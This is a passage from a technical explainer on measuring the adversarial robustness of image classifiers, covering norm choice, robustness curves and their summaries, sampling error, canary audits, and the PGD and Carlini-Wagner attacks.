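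The theorem covers one model at a time. Within a model, the order of images from easiest to hardest to flip is the same in every norm. But c differs between models, so changing the norm stretches their curves by different amounts and can change the curves' order.

For example, give A and B two test images each:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| A, l2 distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, l2 distance | 0.3 | 0.35 |
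| A, l-infinity distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, l-infinity distance | 0.03 | 0.035 |

At an l2 threshold of 0.25, A fails on one image and B on neither. At 0.375, A still fails on one but B fails on both, so their l2 curves cross. In l-infinity, A is at least as good as B at every threshold. Risse and colleagues give a similar example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in l2 but not in l-infinity. A comparison in one norm carries over to the other, at thresholds that differ by a factor of c, only if both models have the same c.

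The distance formula also suggests that training could favour one norm by penalising the dual norm of the weights. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, analysed different penalties for two-class problems. They found that when training data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

### From linear models to neural networks

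A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so c varies from image to image. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that takes two input values and has the parabola x₂ = x₁² as its boundary. They placed points at an l2 distance of 1 from the parabola. These points all fail at the same l2 threshold but at different l-infinity thresholds. For a point directly below the tip, the l-infinity distance is also 1. For a point beside a part of the parabola that rises at 45 degrees, the change can be split equally between the two values, so the distance is only 0.71. Rescaling the thresholds by a single factor therefore cannot turn the curve of failures under one norm into the curve under the other.

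Near a particular image, however, a network often behaves roughly like a linear model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, apply the linear formula to the margin m, which is the network's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The gradient of m, written ∇m, lists how quickly the margin changes with each input value and takes the place of w. The estimated distances are

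l2: m / ‖∇m‖₂  l-infinity: m / ‖∇m‖₁

Suppose two networks each have a margin of 2 on a CIFAR-10 image. The first network's gradient has an l2 norm of 4 and an l1 norm of 100, and the second's has an l2 norm of 5 and an l1 norm of 50. The estimated l2 distances are 0.5 for the first network and 0.4 for the second, so the first ranks as more robust. The estimated l-infinity distances are 0.02 and 0.04, so the second ranks as more robust. The first network relies slightly on many values, like model B, while the second relies more heavily on fewer values.

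*Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on ImageNet photographs that produced the kinds of perturbations these formulas predict. Under l-infinity, most values changed by similar amounts. Under l2, the changes were also widespread, but their sizes followed a power law, with many small changes and a few large ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that a network trained against one pattern does poorly against another because its training did not include the other pattern. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training networks on different patterns.

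The two norms sometimes rank models the same way. They should agree on two networks whose gradients are spread over the input to a similar extent. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness (2025)* describes an experiment on random matrices, which stand in for a network's layers. Adjusting a matrix to increase its maximum amplification of an input in one norm also increased it in the other. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes (2025)*, a comparison of image models used to study the brain, the models' ranking changed only slightly between l2 and l-infinity attacks. Risse and colleagues found that, for one training method, the version trained against l-infinity attacks outperformed the version trained against l2 attacks in both norms.

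### Where the gradient estimate fails

The gradient describes the network only at the original image. *TaFD (2026)* gives the corresponding formula for the average loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. In this formula, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss, plus ε times the average dual norm of the loss gradient, plus a remainder. The remainder becomes negligible only as ε approaches zero, and it is not guaranteed to be small at 8/255.

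If the margin is 2 and falls at a rate of 4 per unit of l2 distance, the estimated distance is 0.5. If the rate doubles to 8 after the first 0.25, the true distance in that direction is 0.375. The estimate may be less reliable for l-infinity at the usual thresholds, because a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 has an l2 norm of 1.74, well above the usual l2 threshold of 0.5.

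The label with the second-highest score may also not be the easiest to reach. Suppose that label is 2 points behind the true one and the gap closes by 4 points per unit of perturbation, while another label is 3 points behind but its gap closes by 10 points per unit. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the lower-scoring label is closer. The closest label can also differ between norms.

The estimate fails most badly when the gradient is zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this in an MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned to filter out any pixel below a cut-off. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l-infinity attack of up to 0.3 couldn't raise them past the cut-off. The gradient through this filter is zero for a black pixel, so the formula predicts that changing the pixel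 has no effect, however large the change.

An l2 attack can exploit those pixels. With a cut-off of 0.3 and an l2 threshold of 2, it can raise 44 black pixels just past the cut-off, or four pixels all the way to white. The network looked robust to gradient-based l2 attacks, but attacks that used only its predictions cut its accuracy to 11.3%.

### When robustness needs different features

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no training can produce a model that is robust in several norms. Their proof uses a task that Tsipras and colleagues had devised, in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong input value equals the label with a fixed probability. Each of d weak values has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak value is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all d is informative.

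In this example, d = 10,000 and α = 5, so η is 0.05, and the strong value matches the label 95% of the time. The sum of the weak values averages +500 or −500, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The table gives the robust accuracy of two simple classifiers, one using only the strong value and the other using only the sum.

| Perturbation allowed | Strong value only | Sum of weak values |
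|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | over 99.9% |
| l-infinity up to 0.1 | 95% | almost 0% |
| l1 up to 2 | 0% | over 99.9% |
| l2 up to 2 | 0% | 99.9% |

An l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 moves the sum by 1,000 but cannot flip the strong value. An l1 perturbation of 2 can flip the strong value from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by at most 2. The two classifiers are robust to different perturbations because they use different features of the input.

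According to the theorem, no classifier can do well on both kinds of perturbation. If the l-infinity threshold is 2η and the l1 threshold is 2, the average of its two error rates is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This is because the l-infinity attack can make the weak values of inputs labelled +1 look like those of inputs labelled −1, and the l1 attack can flip the strong value of inputs labelled −1. The two groups then have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

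Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to every pair of dual norms with p below 2, such as l1.5 and l3. The extension does not cover l2 with l-infinity, because l2 is its own dual. For this task, however, the bound also holds for l2 and l-infinity, because any perturbation with an l1 norm of at most 2 also has an l2 norm of at most 2, so an l2 attacker with that threshold can do everything the l1 attacker can. But the conflict with l2 does not grow with d. Making the weak values look like those of the opposite label takes an l2 norm of 2α, or 10 here, however many weak values there are, while the l1 norm required grows with √d and is 1,000 here. Tramèr and Boneh also cite an earlier proof by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell of a trade-off between l2 and l-infinity for data on two concentric spheres.

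Their second theorem pairs l-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts of the image. If a shift can move the strong value to any of N positions, the average error rate is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

These results show that a conflict can exist, but they don't show that one exists in photographs. Tramèr and Boneh describe such distributions as much simpler than real data. They tested l2 only on MNIST, with thresholds of 0.3 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. A network trained against l-infinity perturbations had 91.1% robust accuracy in l-infinity and 11.3% in l2, while one trained against l2 perturbations had 0.4% in l-infinity and 71.8% in l2.

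They also trained networks against all three norms and measured union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every perturbation that any of the norms allows. The best network reached 52.4%. Without a trade-off, a single network could in principle reach 71.8%, the l2-trained network's accuracy against l2 perturbations and the lowest score among the three networks trained and tested on a single norm. Part of the shortfall came from the training method, because the networks trained against all three norms also learned the cut-off filters that hide gradients. On CIFAR-10, where they tested l-infinity and l1 but not l2, the gap was smaller, with a union accuracy of 61.1% against a possible 66.2%.

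### Training for several norms at once

The distance formulas also explain why robustness to l1 and l-infinity tends to bring some robustness to l2. For any list of weights, the squared l2 norm is at most the largest absolute weight times the l1 norm. Applying this to the three distances shows that a linear model's l2 distance is at least

√(l1 distance × l-infinity distance)

The l2 distances of models A and B both equal this limit. A's distance is 0.2 in all three norms. B's l1 distance is 3 and its l-infinity distance is 0.03, so its l2 distance is √(3 × 0.03) = 0.3.

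Croce and Hein used a slightly sharper version of this result for CIFAR-10. If a linear model withstands l1 perturbations up to 12 and l-infinity perturbations up to 8/255, it must also withstand l2 perturbations up to about 0.61. (They print 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.6138.) If the model isn't assumed to be linear, the guarantee is only 0.22, below the usual l2 threshold of 0.5.

They then trained a small network from scratch on only l1 and l-infinity attacks. Its robust accuracy against l2 attacks was 66.4%, close to the 68.7% of a network trained specifically for l2, so the linear result seems to be a useful guide for real networks. But its robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks was 43.0%, compared with 48.1% for a network trained only for that norm.

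Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. With the standard optimiser, a network trained only on l-infinity attacks scored 45.8% in l-infinity, 58.2% in l2 and 8.1% in l1. A second network, trained on both l-infinity and l1 attacks, scored 40.8%, 64.9% and 52.2%, and its union accuracy was 40.4%, compared with 8.1% for the first. The second network is better in l2 and worse in l-infinity, although neither was trained on l2 attacks.

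Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tried to avoid the compromise by combining specialists. They trained one network against l1 and another against l-infinity, then connected their weights by a curved path and trained the path so that the networks along it were also robust. Networks near each end were most robust in the norm used to train that end, while l2 robustness peaked at two points in between. Their final model takes some layers from several networks along the path and chooses among them for each image. They left out the networks whose robustness was most uneven across norms, because an attacker could steer an image towards a specialist that is weak in the norm the attack uses. Their model's union accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier method they tested, by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 ImageNet classes.

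Which norm limits union accuracy depends on the thresholds. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 for three sets of thresholds:

| Thresholds (l1, l2, l-infinity) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 48.3% | 65.8% | 46.0% | 44.6% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 59.1% | 64.9% | 73.3% | 59.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 51.1% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 37.1% |

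The lowest score is for l-infinity in the first row, l1 in the second and l2 in the third. The l2 score is almost 20 points higher than the l-infinity score in the first row but 6 points lower in the third, where the l2 threshold is three times as large. A higher robust accuracy in l2 than in l-infinity therefore does not mean that a network is inherently better at resisting l2 perturbations.

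## Curves of success rate against threshold, and the numbers that summarise them

A robust accuracy figure applies to only one threshold. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a network trained against perturbations of up to 0.1, which had a robust accuracy of 72.98% at that threshold. At 0.2, its robust accuracy was 8.35% (835 of 10,000 test images). These two figures don't show how accuracy falls between 0.1 and 0.2. A robustness curve does, because it plots robust accuracy, or the error rate, at every threshold.

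### From minimal distances to a curve

The curve follows directly from the minimal distances of the test images. An attacker with threshold ε can flip every image whose minimal distance is at most ε, so

error rate at ε = (number of images with minimal distance ≤ ε) / (number of images)

Robust accuracy is 1 minus this error rate. Risse and colleagues describe the curve as the distribution of the shortest distances from the test inputs to the classifier's boundaries.

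Sorting the distances for N images from smallest to largest gives the points where the curve drops. Robust accuracy starts at 100% and falls by 1/N at each distance in the list, which produces a staircase. Images that the model already gets wrong have distance zero, so their drops bring the curve down to clean accuracy before the attacker changes anything.

Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name "robustness curve" in 2019, plot the error rate, so their curves rise with the threshold and a better model has a lower curve. Scionis and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy, which falls with the threshold, so a better model has a higher curve. The two plots contain the same information. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the images on which the classifier changes its answer, whether or not its original answer was right, so the curve starts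 at zero however inaccurate the classifier is.

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so one run produces the whole curve. A fixed-threshold attack only succeeds or fails at the threshold it is given, so Dong and colleagues repeat it on each image in a binary search. If the range runs from 0 to 16 grey levels, the search starts at 8, then moves to 4 if the attack succeeded or to 12 if it failed. Each step halves the remaining interval, so eight steps locate the smallest successful threshold to within a sixteenth of a grey level. The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one threshold would also succeed at any larger one, but real attacks search imperfectly and can fail at the larger threshold.

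Attacks can overestimate minimal distances but never underestimate them, so a measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one. Drawing the curve also takes a lot of computation, which Risse and colleagues name as a limitation for large networks and datasets.

### Two models with the same mean distance

Suppose two models, unrelated to the linear models A and B above, each classify ten images. Their minimal l-infinity distances, in grey levels, are:

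- model A: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 16;
- model B: 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8.

Each model gets one unaltered image wrong, so both have a clean accuracy of 90%. Counting the distances above each threshold gives their robust accuracies.

| Threshold, grey levels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 40% | 50% |
| 7 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 30% | 0% |
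| 12 | 10% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 4/255, B looks far more robust, classifying 90% of images correctly against A's 50%. At 8/255, A still gets 30% right and B gets none. Both thresholds are common in papers on CIFAR-10, and a paper that used only one would report a large advantage for B at 4/255 or for A at 8/255.

The median distance is the threshold at which robust accuracy reaches 50%. For A, five images are still classified correctly at any threshold from 4 up to 6, and the median is by convention the midpoint, 5. For B, the range is 6 to 7, so the median is 6.5.

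The distances add up to 60 for each model, so both means are 6. The mean also equals the area under the accuracy curve. To see why, draw each image as a horizontal strip that is one tenth high and as long as the image's minimal distance. Stacked with the longest at the bottom, the ten strips exactly fill the region under the staircase. Their total area is one tenth of the sum of the distances, which is the mean. For N images with distances d₁ to d_N,

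area under the accuracy curve = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

Model B's staircase confirms this. It stays at 90% for 5 grey levels, then at 70%, 50% and 30% for one level each, so the area under it is 4.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 6. The two areas are equal because A's lead at large thresholds exactly offsets B's lead at small ones.

### What each summary leaves out

Researchers often measure the area only up to a cut-off, not to the point where the curve reaches zero. This area equals the average distance when every distance above the cut-off is replaced by the cut-off. With a cut-off of 8, A's last three distances become 8, which lowers its average to 4.7. None of B's distances is above 8, so its average stays at 6.

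| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4 | 50% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at 8 | 30% | 0% |
| Median distance | 5 | 6.5 |
| Mean distance | 6 | 6 |
| Area up to 8 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Area from 8 to 16 | 1.3 | 0 |

Robust accuracy at 8 and the area under the curve up to 8 rank the models in opposite orders, although both seem to describe robustness "up to 8/255". Robust accuracy at 8 depends only on how many images have a distance above 8. The area also depends on the distances below 8, so a model scores higher if an image fails at 7 rather than at 1.

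A success rate at a single threshold records only whether each distance is above or below that threshold. At a threshold of 4, an image with a distance of 4.1 counts the same as one with a distance of 16. This can favour training methods that move the decision boundary just past the tested threshold. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with a training threshold of 0.1. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1. The researchers suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to the threshold, which a curve can help detect but cannot prevent.

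The median depends only on the middle of the list. If A's largest distance rose from 16 to 100, or its distances of 1, 2 and 3 all fell to 0.1, its median would still be 5. The median is also zero for any model that gets more than half of the unaltered images wrong. ALP, one of the defended ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues tested, has a clean accuracy of 49.0%, so its median distance over all images is zero in every norm, however hard it is to flip the images it classifies correctly.

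The mean uses every distance but is sensitive to the largest ones. If A's most robust image had a distance of 36 instead of 16, the mean would rise from 6 to 8, and A would appear a third more robust because of one image. A cut-off limits this effect, but the choice of cut-off is a judgement. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, recommend the area over a stated range of thresholds. Because they evaluate attacks, they measure the area under the success curve, and a larger area means a better attack. Their method divides the range into parts, keeps the best result in each part from several attack settings, and joins the points with straight lines or fits a fifth-order polynomial. Straight lines are safer, because a fitted polynomial can wrongly show the success rate falling as the threshold rises.

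The area also mixes robustness with clean accuracy. A model that labels six of ten images correctly, each with a distance of 10, has the same area as one that labels all ten correctly, each with a distance of 6. Cinà and colleagues warn that areas are not fairly comparable across models with different clean accuracies. Any single score has to weigh one quality against the other, but the area does so implicitly. Reporting clean accuracy beside the area shows the difference between such models.

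For comparing attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, correct the area for clean accuracy. They first build a best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. They then calculate a score called local optimality:

(c × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c × ε₀ − area for the best attack)

Here c is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest threshold at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that always matches the best one scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds scores 0. Suppose the distances listed for model A are the best found, so c is 0.9 and ε₀ is 16. If another attack finds distances that are all 25% larger, its area up to 16 is 7.1 instead of 6, and its score is (14.4 − 7.1) / (14.4 − 6) = 0.87. An attack's overall rank is based on its average score over several models.

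### When an attack finds nothing

An attack sometimes finds no misclassified version of an image, so the list of distances has no entry for that image. The curve can represent this without special treatment. If an attack on model A missed the two images at 12 and 16, the measured accuracy would level off at 20% instead of falling to zero.

The success rate at 8 and the area up to 8 stay the same, because those two images survive at 8 anyway. The median also stays the same if missing distances count as larger than any found, although there is no median if the attack misses more than half of the images. The area up to 16 rises from 6 to 6.4.

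The mean causes the most trouble. Counting a missing distance as infinite makes the mean infinite, and averaging only the successes can make it too low. For model A, averaging only the successes gives 32/8 = 4, below the true mean of 6. The attack then seems to find smaller perturbations because it failed on the hardest images. A mean distance is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate beside it.

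In the CIFAR-10 tests for *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues found that one implementation of an l1 attack succeeded on only 38% of images, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. When the size is unlimited, a success rate below 100% is usually caused by a fault in the attack's search rather than by the model's robustness.

### All images or only the correctly labelled ones

The choice of denominator described earlier affects the whole curve. Clean and robust accuracy are enough to work out the rate over correctly labelled images:

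success rate over correctly labelled images = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

When the success rate covers only images the model classifies correctly without an attack, its curve starts at zero for every model, because a threshold of zero cannot flip a correct answer. This rate can favour a model that is less accurate both with and without an attack, even though the shared starting point makes models with different clean accuracies look easier to compare. For example, the success rate is 33% for a model with 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, and 50% for a model with 90% and 45%. If the rate instead counts all misclassified images as a share of all images, it is 60% for the first model and 55% for the second.

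The denominator sometimes changes within a paper. Dong and colleagues, for example, switch to dividing by all images when an attack aims at a chosen wrong label.

Means have the same ambiguity. Each model already gets one of its ten images wrong, and leaving that image out raises both means from 6 to 6.7. The mean over all images is the clean accuracy times the mean over correctly labelled images, so a reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert one mean to the other.

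### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give slightly different results. For a robust accuracy of p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dong and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, which at p = 50% gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 points either way. Cinà and colleagues used 5,000 images for *AttackBench*, which narrows the interval to 1.4 points either way. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 narrow it to about 1 point.

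These intervals describe one model at one threshold. When two models are tested on the same 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their robust accuracies depends on how many images only one of them gets correct under attack. Suppose the robust accuracies are 45% and 47%. If only the first model is correct on 20 images and only the second on 40, the standard error is 0.8 points, and the 2-point lead is probably real. If those counts are 140 and 160, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the same lead could easily be chance. Published tables rarely give these counts, so a reader usually can't tell which case applies.

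A whole curve needs a wider margin of error than a single point on it, because the margin must hold at every threshold at once. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve from 1,000 images has at least a 95% probability of staying within 4.3 percentage points of the full population's curve at all thresholds.

The median also has a sampling error, measured in grey levels. Near the median, an error of 3.1 percentage points in accuracy moves the point where the curve crosses 50%. If accuracy falls by 5 points per grey level, which is typical of the small defended networks that Risse and colleagues tested, the crossing point moves by about 0.6 grey levels.

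None of these margins accounts for a weak attack. Unlike sampling error, which can move the curve up or down, a weak attack only moves it up, and adding more images does not correct this.

### Why no short list of thresholds is enough

Risse and colleagues object that researchers usually pick a threshold without giving concrete reasons for it. The choice would matter less if models ranked in the same order at every threshold, but the order can change. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of thresholds with no member in common, there is a distribution of data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error rate at every threshold in the first set and the other has the lower error rate at every threshold in the second.

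Their proof places the data on a line, as in this small example. Suppose the two sets are {2, 6} and {4, 8}. Three inputs labelled "low" lie at −9, −13 and −13, and four inputs labelled "high" lie at 11, 11, 15 and 15. One classifier labels everything above −8 "high", and the other labels everything above 8 "high", so both classify all seven inputs correctly.

The classifier with its boundary at −8 is close to the "low" inputs, at distances of 1, 5 and 5. The classifier with its boundary at 8 is close to the "high" inputs, at distances of 3, 3, 7 and 7. In both cases the remaining inputs are at least 17 away, too far to matter. Counting the errors at each threshold gives:

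| Threshold | Boundary at −8 | Boundary at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 4 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The boundary at 8 gives fewer errors at thresholds 2 and 6, and the boundary at −8 gives fewer at 4 and 8. The two lists of distances can be chosen independently because each boundary is close to a different group of inputs. The example can be extended to more thresholds by adding inputs, placed so that the boundary with fewer errors keeps alternating.

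The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, so a ranking that holds at several tested thresholds may not hold at the thresholds in between. It doesn't show that reversals are common, although Risse and colleagues also found changes of order among real CIFAR-10 models.

If one model's accuracy curve is above another's at every threshold, that model is also at least as good in median, mean and area, so the choice of summary hardly matters. If the curves cross, the plot shows where, but someone still has to decide which thresholds are important. Risse and colleagues accept that some way of judging whether a perturbation is large or small is still necessary.

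The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the perturbation size. Wu and colleagues compared two gradient-based attacks, BIM and MIA, on CIFAR-10 and found that their l2 success curves crossed near 100%. MIA was stronger at smaller perturbations and BIM at larger ones, so two papers that tested them at different sizes could rank them differently and both be correct.

### Security evaluation curves for spam and malware

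Security researchers were drawing such curves before adversarial images became popular. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli used them to choose a spam filter. They trained eight filters on 10,000 emails, one for each combination of two kinds of linear classifier and four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. They then tested the filters on the next 10,000 emails, letting a spammer change more and more words per message by either adding words typical of legitimate email or disguising words typical of spam.

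The simulated spammer changed the words with the largest weights first. Against a linear filter, no other attack with the same number of changes lowers the spam score more, so a more thorough search would not change the curves.

All eight filters performed about equally on unaltered email, but their performance fell at very different rates as more words were changed. Each filter's performance reached zero after 30 to 50 changes, when every spam message got through. A logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead throughout, which a test on unaltered email alone would not have shown.

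*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) plotted the share of malicious PDF files that several detectors missed as an attacker added up to 50 keywords to each file. Each detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Attacks on the linear detectors nearly always succeeded after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, mainly because the attacker's search stalled where the gradient was almost zero. A modified search evaded them more often.

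Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, brought the method to image classifiers under the name "security evaluation curve". They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on unaltered inputs becomes the less accurate of the two as the attack grows stronger. They also plot real curves for the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which recognises 28 objects. A defence that rejected inputs too far from the training images helped only against small l2 perturbations, and it reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

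Biggio and Roli also dispute the idea that an adversarial example should be as small as possible. An attacker who may change an image by up to ε would do better to use the whole allowance to produce a confident error than to stop just past the decision boundary. Both approaches still give the same curve if their searches are perfect, because a perturbation within ε can change an image's classification exactly when the image's minimal distance is at most ε.

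Göpfert and colleagues did not cite any of this work when they proposed robustness curves in 2019. *AttackBench* does credit it.

### How often papers report a curve

Risse and colleagues examined how 22 papers on adversarial robustness from NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020 reported their results. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for at least two, and five for a wide range of thresholds.

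Three of those last five papers analysed randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It gives a guaranteed distance for each image, so a curve requires little extra work. A fourth derived a theoretical bound that depends on the threshold. Only one of the 22 papers, by Maini and colleagues, measured a complete curve without using randomisation.

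Papers that introduced attacks reported results in a similar way. Wu and colleagues listed how 24 attacks had been compared with earlier ones. All 24 comparisons used one or more individual points. Twelve also included curves, but none summarised its curves with a number.

More recent practice is mixed. Scionis and colleagues treated the curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness in 2026, and Cinà and colleagues recommended it in 2025 because an attack that does well at one threshold may do poorly at another. But RobustBench still ranks the models in each of its tables at a single nominal threshold, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports results for the network described above at two thresholds. A curve doesn't settle a comparison by itself. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues for plotting curves and leaving readers to compare them by eye.

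### Auditing the most fragile inputs

Averages can hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. In the ten-image example, models A and B have the same mean distance, but the most fragile correctly labelled image has a distance of 1 under A and 5 under B. Jung and Szyller (2026) make the same objection to robust accuracy in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A model with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 may still have inputs that fail under far smaller changes, and the 90% figure doesn't show how small those changes are.

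Their remedy is to plant "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels, and test how easily an attack can restore the right ones. The audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, find the wrong label with the highest score and use the gradient to estimate how small the true label's lead over it could become within the threshold.
2. Select the images with the smallest estimated leads, and replace their true labels with those wrong ones.
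3. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep only the canaries to which it gives the planted label.
4. Search for a small perturbation that makes the model return to the true label, at thresholds from 1/255 to 8/255.

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 network learned CIFAR-10 by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Of the 50,000 training images, 500 (1%) were canaries, which carried planted false labels. The network learned the planted label for 337 of them. The attack restored the true label for 61.13% of these 337 at a threshold of 4/255, and for 91.10% (307) at 8/255. An ordinary attack on the same network at 8/255 flipped only 36.82% of the test images that the network had labelled correctly.

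The audit also distinguished between defences that look alike in ordinary tests, such as TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training. MART did slightly better by the usual measures. Its robust accuracy was 52.72%, compared with 49.79% for TRADES, and ordinary attacks succeeded against it at a rate of 35.49%, compared with 38.65%. But MART did much worse in the audit, where its canary recovery rate was 88.59% and that of TRADES was 64.29%.

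Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on two defences that guarantee a safe distance for each image. No attack succeeded within the guaranteed distance, but that distance was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. For randomised smoothing, the average guaranteed l2 distance was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

These results show that a model can have very fragile regions that its robust accuracy does not reveal. However, they do not show that 91% of its most fragile ordinary images would fail, because changing the network's answer on a canary may be easier than changing a correct answer. The network had to memorise a wrong answer for each canary, and the attack pushes the network back towards the answer that similar training images support.

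One of Jung and Szyller's control experiments supports this reading. Using TRADES training with randomly chosen canaries and planted labels, they still found a recovery rate of 52.27%, compared with 38.78% for ordinary attacks. About half of the gap between canaries and ordinary images therefore remained even when they did not search for fragile examples. But the network learned only 88 of the random canaries, so this estimate is rough. Planting canaries also changes the model under test. In the main experiment, clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16%.

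The control experiment also shows the effect of averaging only the successes. The mean distance at recovery was 4.09 grey levels for the random canaries and 5.11 for the selected ones. Because the mean leaves out every canary that the attack had not recovered by 8/255, the random canaries look more fragile, even though the attack recovered fewer of them.

A simpler check, which needs no retraining, is to report a low percentile of the distances, such as the distance below which 5% of correctly labelled images fail. This would summarise the start of the robustness curve, which shows the most fragile images in the test set. The check is less thorough than the audit because it covers only images that happen to be in the test set. It also needs a large test set, because 5% of 900 correctly labelled images is only 45.

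## How the smallest perturbation is searched for, and what a failed search does to the numbers

A formula gives the minimal distance for a linear model, but for a neural network an attack has to search for it. The search can stop too early or in the wrong place, so the distance it returns depends on the attack as well as the model.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common fixed-threshold attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack moves every value once, by the full threshold ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it with l-infinity thresholds, where it works as follows:

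1. Start from a random point at which every value is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to that limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the label.

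Suppose ε is 8 grey levels, α is 2, and a value that was originally 100 starts at 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection in step 4 returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other values have moved, the next step takes it back to 106, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make. For an l2 threshold, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. If the norm is 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the projection multiplies every change by 0.5/0.6.

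The loss has many local peaks, and PGD can stop at any of them. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, but accepted that isolated higher ones might exist.

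Later tests at the same thresholds mostly gave similar results. Brendel and colleagues list the best outside evaluations of the two defended networks from that work, in which robust accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.4% on MNIST and from 47.0% to 44.7% on CIFAR-10.

### Searching over ε for each image

The binary search over thresholds described earlier turns PGD's successes and failures into a distance for each image.

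Suppose an image has a minimal distance of 5.3 grey levels and the search covers 0 to 16. A reliable attack succeeds at 8, fails at 4, succeeds at 6, fails at 5 and succeeds at 5.5, so the search returns 5.5 after five attempts. If the attack had wrongly failed at 6, the search would have continued only between 6 and 8. Even with no further mistakes, the result would be at least 13% too large.

The repeated attempts also have to share the available computation. A PGD step normally takes two passes through the network, a forward pass to calculate the scores and a backward pass to calculate the gradient. A limit of 2,000 passes therefore allows 1,000 steps at one threshold, or 100 steps at each of ten thresholds.

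### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Minimum-norm attacks look for the distance directly. The l2 attack of Carlini and Wagner has no threshold. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

If the attack accepts any wrong label, f is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, or zero if that difference is negative. The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pushes the model towards an error, and the weight c sets the balance between them.

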